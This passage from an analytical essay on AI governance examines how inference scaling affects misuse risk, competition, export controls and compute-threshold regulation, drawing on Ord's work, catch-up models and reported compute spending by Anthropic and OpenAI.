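In October, Ord claimed only that inference scaling would "somewhat" reduce the importance of stolen and open weights, and he made an exception for people who need just a few results. Someone looking for the information to make a chemical or biological weapon doesn't have to serve millions of customers, and 14 long tasks a day on a rented server might be enough. In such cases, inference scaling increases the danger because it lets more models reach the necessary level of capability. This exception removes much of the reassurance in Ord's claim, since some of the worst kinds of misuse require only a few successes.

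Greater use of inference compute would also end equal access to AI. In the Forethought version, Ord recalls that a dollar a day used to buy everyone the same quality of AI assistance. By early 2025, OpenAI was charging ten times as much for the version that used the most inference compute. Wealthier users can now buy better answers, particularly on tasks that take people a long time or reward methodical work.

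Ord also expects the industry's structure to change. Like software companies, AI companies have had high development costs and low costs for each extra customer, which favours a few large firms. If each customer became expensive to serve, smaller firms might find it easier to compete. Inference can also run in many places, whereas training works best in a single large data centre. Governments that watch the biggest data centres would therefore find it harder to know who has advanced AI, and rules that require cloud companies to identify their customers would be less effective.

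### If the inference goes into training

Most of these conclusions reverse when a developer uses inference compute to produce training data, as AlphaGo Zero did with search. The developer pays for that compute once, and the trained parameters retain much of the benefit. Anyone who steals the parameters, or downloads them from an open-weight release, gets that benefit without paying for the compute. If the trained model needs less reasoning to reach the same result, its owner can also run more copies as soon as it is ready, and the first human-level systems could be cheap to run.

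Outsiders might also know less about the best models. According to Ord, compute used to generate training data counts towards the European Union's threshold, but the oversight applies only when the company places the model on the EU market. A company could go through several rounds of generating data and training on it, and keep the improved models to itself. Officials and the public couldn't try them, so their eventual release would be more of a shock. Ord therefore thinks it would be very valuable to require companies to disclose what their current systems can do and how they plan to improve them in the near term.

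He was unsure the loop would work for general language models, because it might level off early, need a larger model at each step or take too long per round. In October 2025, he had seen no laboratory use it successfully. By August 2026, Ruiloba Portilla thought the preconditions were clearly in place, because models had become smaller relative to their training data and inference had become much cheaper. He estimated that the cost of running one broad set of benchmarks was falling 73-fold a year, though other ways of averaging his data gave figures from 27-fold to 32,000-fold. Public data can't show whether companies run the loop.

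### Where followers catch up

Falling prices and distillation give smaller developers a way to catch up, whatever the leaders do with their compute. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers of cheaper open-weight models have often matched expensive proprietary ones in less than a year. The paper takes that figure from work published in 2024 and 2025, and calls the evidence on whether the gap is growing sparse and mixed. Even if the lag is short, not everyone will have the same abilities, because a downloaded model still needs chips to run on.

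*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) makes the theoretical case for catching up. It compares two developers who each start with a $1,000 training budget. One keeps the same budget, while the other increases it about 3.6-fold a year. Each year, better chips give both developers 1.4 times as much compute per dollar, and better methods make that compute 2.8 times as effective. Effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold a year for the first and 14-fold for the second.

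A model's loss, its average error in predicting text, falls towards a floor as effective compute C grows. The distance from the floor is proportional to C^(−0.155), so after t years the gap between the two developers is

gap = A × (3.9^t × C₀)^(−0.155) − A × (14^t × C₀)^(−0.155),

where C₀ is the compute they both start with and A is a constant. The gap widens for about three years, then shrinks, because both terms approach zero. The timing is uncertain. With an older estimate of the exponent, 0.057, the gap doesn't peak for nine or ten years.

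People who only want to run models can catch up faster. Gundlach and colleagues assume that a fixed budget per token pays to run an effectively nine times larger model each year. A model ten times larger takes 100 times as much training compute when developers increase data in step with size, so a modest budget soon pays to run the largest model available. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, the gap between the best model and the best one priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens did shrink sharply. But when they compared models by number of parameters, the gap looked constant or growing. Their calculation also holds the number of tokens per task fixed, so it leaves out most of what inference scaling adds.

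All three also worked on the later paper, which shows that the conclusion depends on the measure. If a measure has a ceiling, as a test score does at 100%, the two developers always converge eventually. On a measure with no ceiling, they converge only if it grows more slowly than log(log C), where C is compute, assuming fairly regular growth. This is the boundary because the gap between their values of log(log C) stays constant. If their compute is a^t and b^t, one logarithm gives t × log a and t × log b, which keep moving apart but have a constant ratio. A second logarithm turns that ratio into a constant difference.

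Reliability can be measured on a bounded or an unbounded scale. A success rate can't exceed 100%, but the number of nines in it (99%, 99.9%, 99.99%) has no limit. Fogelson and colleagues derive that the number of nines rises in proportion to the logarithm of training compute, and that halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much compute. If a model makes an error with probability ε at each step, it has an even chance of finishing a job of about 0.69/ε steps without an error.

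The table applies these formulas to the two developers, starting each with one error in ten steps.

| Years | Error rate, fixed budget | Error rate, growing budget | Steps at 50% success, fixed budget | Steps at 50% success, growing budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 7 | 7 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 1.3% | 20 | 53 |
| 10 | 1.2% | 0.17% | 57 | 414 |
| 20 | 0.14% | 0.003% | 478 | 24,700 |

After 20 years, the error rates differ by only about 0.14 percentage points, but the developer with the growing budget can finish jobs about 50 times longer. A user who checks an agent's work after each short task would hardly notice the difference, while one who wants to leave an agent alone for as long as possible would always want the model with more compute behind it.

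The last row is not a forecast, because a $1,000 budget that grows 3.6-fold a year would pass $100 trillion in 20 years, which is close to the world's annual output. Fogelson and colleagues point out that the race can continue only if revenue grows fast enough to pay for it. They also assume that everyone benefits from better methods, so followers would catch up more slowly if leading companies kept their advances secret. Even a tiny lead can be worth a lot when one company wins the whole contract.

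The same reasoning applies to inference budgets. If two users have equally trained models but one user's token budget grows faster, their benchmark scores still converge, because extra attempts can't push a score past 100%. Time horizons have no such ceiling, but so far the gains from extra inference have levelled off there too. Fogelson and colleagues leave open what happens when training and inference budgets grow together. AISI found that newer models generally gained more from large inference budgets, which suggests that an actor with large budgets for both training and inference could keep a lead for longer than either budget alone would allow.

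Who can use a model's dangerous abilities depends on how the harm occurs. Most of the harm may become possible once a model can guide a novice through the key steps of making a weapon, and many developers will eventually have such a model. Harm that grows with the number of targets or the speed of an attack depends more on how many copies of the model an attacker can run, so hardware remains a limit.

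### How leading companies divide their compute

The best evidence on how a leading developer uses its compute comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before a planned public share sale. The table covers the first half of 2026 and is based on Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The filing gives the $8.95 billion total and the cost of serving customers, and Tom's Hardware estimated the other two amounts.

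| Use of compute | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | At most $2.38 billion | 27% |
| Free access to Claude | At most $0.64 billion | 7% |
| Training, research and internal use | At least $5.93 billion | 66% |

The last row includes a lot of inference, because Anthropic's staff use Claude in their own work and reinforcement learning requires the model to generate many attempts. Anthropic runs its chips as a single shared pool and doesn't disclose how it divides them, so outsiders can't work out how much of the $5.93 billion paid for training in the strict sense.

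Jones measured how training compute can be traded for inference compute in the board game Hex. At that rate, a developer would minimise total compute by using about 46% of it to serve users. Anthropic used a much smaller share, but this calculation leaves out experiments, which are a large part of research. Anthropic also reports that customers wanted more compute than it had available, so the low share is partly due to a shortage.

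These accounts look more like the scenario in which inference is used for development than the one in which it is used to serve customers. They show no sign yet that the cost of serving each customer has changed the business in the way Ord expected. Anthropic kept 85% of its revenue after paying to serve its customers, up from 12% a year earlier. Tom's Hardware puts the figure at 66% after partner fees and marketing are also subtracted. But six months of results from one company are a narrow basis for a general conclusion, and OpenAI's results for 2025 were weaker.

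OpenAI has published no comparable accounts. *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (Jacobs) reports figures from documents that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained. OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development, of which $10.59 billion went to Microsoft, and its cost of revenue was $7.5 billion. Neither total is purely compute. Research spending, for example, also includes salaries.

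The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* reports, based on The Information's account of internal documents, that OpenAI's gross margin fell from 40% to 33% in 2025. The cost of running its models had quadrupled, partly because it had to buy expensive capacity at short notice. The article also gives projections from early 2026, in which OpenAI expected to spend $665 billion on training and running models through 2030. Nearly $440 billion of that, about two thirds, was for training. This is close to Anthropic's share for development, although the categories may not match. Because OpenAI's projections reached the public third-hand, they are much weaker evidence than a filing with the US securities regulator.

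Anthropic's compute spending has since risen further, to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year. Demand again exceeded Anthropic's capacity, so it also bought $5 billion of short-term compute at much higher prices than in its long-term contracts (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*).

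The same article gives Anthropic's total commitments as about $895 billion, almost all of it for computing power, equipment leases and data centres. About $70 billion falls due within 12 months, and the company had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. Spending could differ from this total, which includes, for example, up to $120.5 billion for SpaceXAI under contracts that either side can cancel on 90 days' notice once their initial periods end in early 2027.

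Few companies could raise such sums. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes plans by the largest developers that would cost far more than their current profits, and possibly more than they can raise themselves. But its analysis of Anthropic suggests that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to further growth.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI may have had slightly more compute than Google DeepMind at the end of 2025, but DeepMind's share of Google's chips could have been equivalent to between 1 million and 2.5 million H100s. Anthropic was almost certainly well behind OpenAI, and SpaceXAI was probably fifth among the leading developers. OpenAI had committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026.

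Most of the world's AI compute is probably not used for these developers' frontier work, so other companies have chips to run models they didn't train. The amount of inference those chips can do is also growing faster than their raw speed. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that capacity for agent workloads grew 4.6-fold while total compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. This implies that each unit of compute could do about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier.

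### Chips and Chinese developers

The United States restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. There are few public figures on how Chinese developers divide their compute. When Epoch AI broke down spending at AI companies with enough available data, it could include only two from China, MiniMax and Z.ai.

A shortage of chips affects the three abilities differently. A developer with a tenth as many chips as a rival can still train the example model, but the run takes 1,000 days instead of 100 unless the developer finds a more efficient method. It can also run the finished model at the full 100 million tokens per task and get equally good results. But even if it uses all its chips for this and leaves none for research, it can do only 450 such tasks a day, compared with the rival's 4,500.

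Fogelson and colleagues conclude that export controls only delay a rival on abilities that have a ceiling, provided the rival's effective compute keeps growing. If effective compute per dollar grows 3.9-fold a year, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute reaches a given level about 1.7 years after the leader. If the controls also keep the rival from using better chips, so that it gains only from better methods, the delay is about 2.2 years. The delay grows if the leader's budget keeps rising faster than the rival's. For abilities without a ceiling, the controls can preserve a lasting gap.

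Ord expects controls on chips to become less effective at limiting the spread of AI if inference becomes more important, because many more suppliers can provide compute for inference than for a huge training run. That makes it easier to obtain enough compute for a few demanding tasks. A country that wants to run millions of such tasks still needs a large amount of compute in total, however many data centres it uses. A Chinese developer can partly get around the controls by publishing its model's parameters, since foreign users then run the model on their own chips, but this doesn't increase the developer's computing capacity at home.

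### Laws that count training compute

Several laws use training compute to identify the models or companies that need more oversight. The EU's AI Act places extra requirements on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A US executive order, since rescinded, required companies to report on models above 10²⁶ FLOP. California's SB 53 uses the same 10²⁶ figure, together with company revenue, to decide which firms must meet its transparency requirements. Such a threshold lets a regulator single out a few models without examining all the others.

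Inference scaling weakens the link between training compute and what a model can do. In the Forethought version, Ord gives a rule of thumb:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference.

The example model took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, just below the EU's threshold. By this rule, ten times as much inference compute per task makes it perform like a model trained with about 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above that threshold. With 100 times as much, it performs like a model trained with about 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above California's threshold too. Ord's example starts with a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and uses 10,000 times as much inference compute. This is equivalent to increasing training compute by 2.8 orders of magnitude, to close to 10²⁷ FLOP.

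In February, Ord thought extra inference compute threatened to break regulation based on training-compute thresholds. By October, he wrote only that it complicated matters and that regulators need not abandon the thresholds. Models above the thresholds can benefit from extra inference too, so the most capable systems will probably still be among those with the most training compute.

Ruiloba Portilla's finding that scores level off as token use grows supports this milder view, but his exchange rate on GPQA is less reassuring. There, using about 14 times as many tokens makes up for having a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, if scores never levelled off, 10,000 times as many tokens would be worth about 2,800 times as much training compute, which is more than Ord's rule gives. So the case for the thresholds depends on scores levelling off, and newer models can usually use more tokens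 before that happens.

Regulators could simply lower the threshold to leave a margin. If they want to cover everything that performs like a 10²⁶ FLOP model, and users can increase inference compute 100-fold, the threshold would be about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP under Ord's rule. This lower threshold would cover many more models, including some that nobody runs with that much inference compute.

Ord suggests keeping 10²⁶ FLOP for ordinary models and adding a lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴, for models whose later training lets them make good use of heavy inference. He recognises that this makes the rules more complicated and less clear. Since he wrote, developers have come to give most leading models this kind of training, so in practice the lower threshold would apply to nearly all of them.

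MIRI's technical governance team has proposed much stricter limits as part of an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. As Ruiloba Portilla describes it, the agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and oversight for those above 10²² FLOP. A separate ban on post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP would limit how far a developer could improve an existing model with reinforcement learning, but not how much compute someone could use to run it.

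One alternative is to add inference compute to the legal total, but this would change what the law regulates. Whether a model exceeded the threshold would depend on which customer was using it. In the Forethought version, Ord calls this a different and harder kind of rule, because the current laws are meant to regulate dangerous models rather than dangerous uses of them.

Regulators could instead test what a model can do with a large inference budget. Ord notes that the AI Act already lets the EU's AI Office designate a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, whereas SB 53 gives California no such option. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also requires developers to account for inference compute when they assess risks. Choosing the budget is difficult, because a test with a small budget can miss an ability, and a regulator can't afford to test every model at the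 budget of the richest possible user.

Another option is to regulate companies rather than individual models. Ord thinks the risk of secret progress inside companies strengthens the case for this, since such rules could cover models that a company never releases. California's revenue test partly does this. Revenue is a reasonable sign that a company serves many customers, but the test could miss a well-funded developer that sells little and uses most of its compute to improve its own models.
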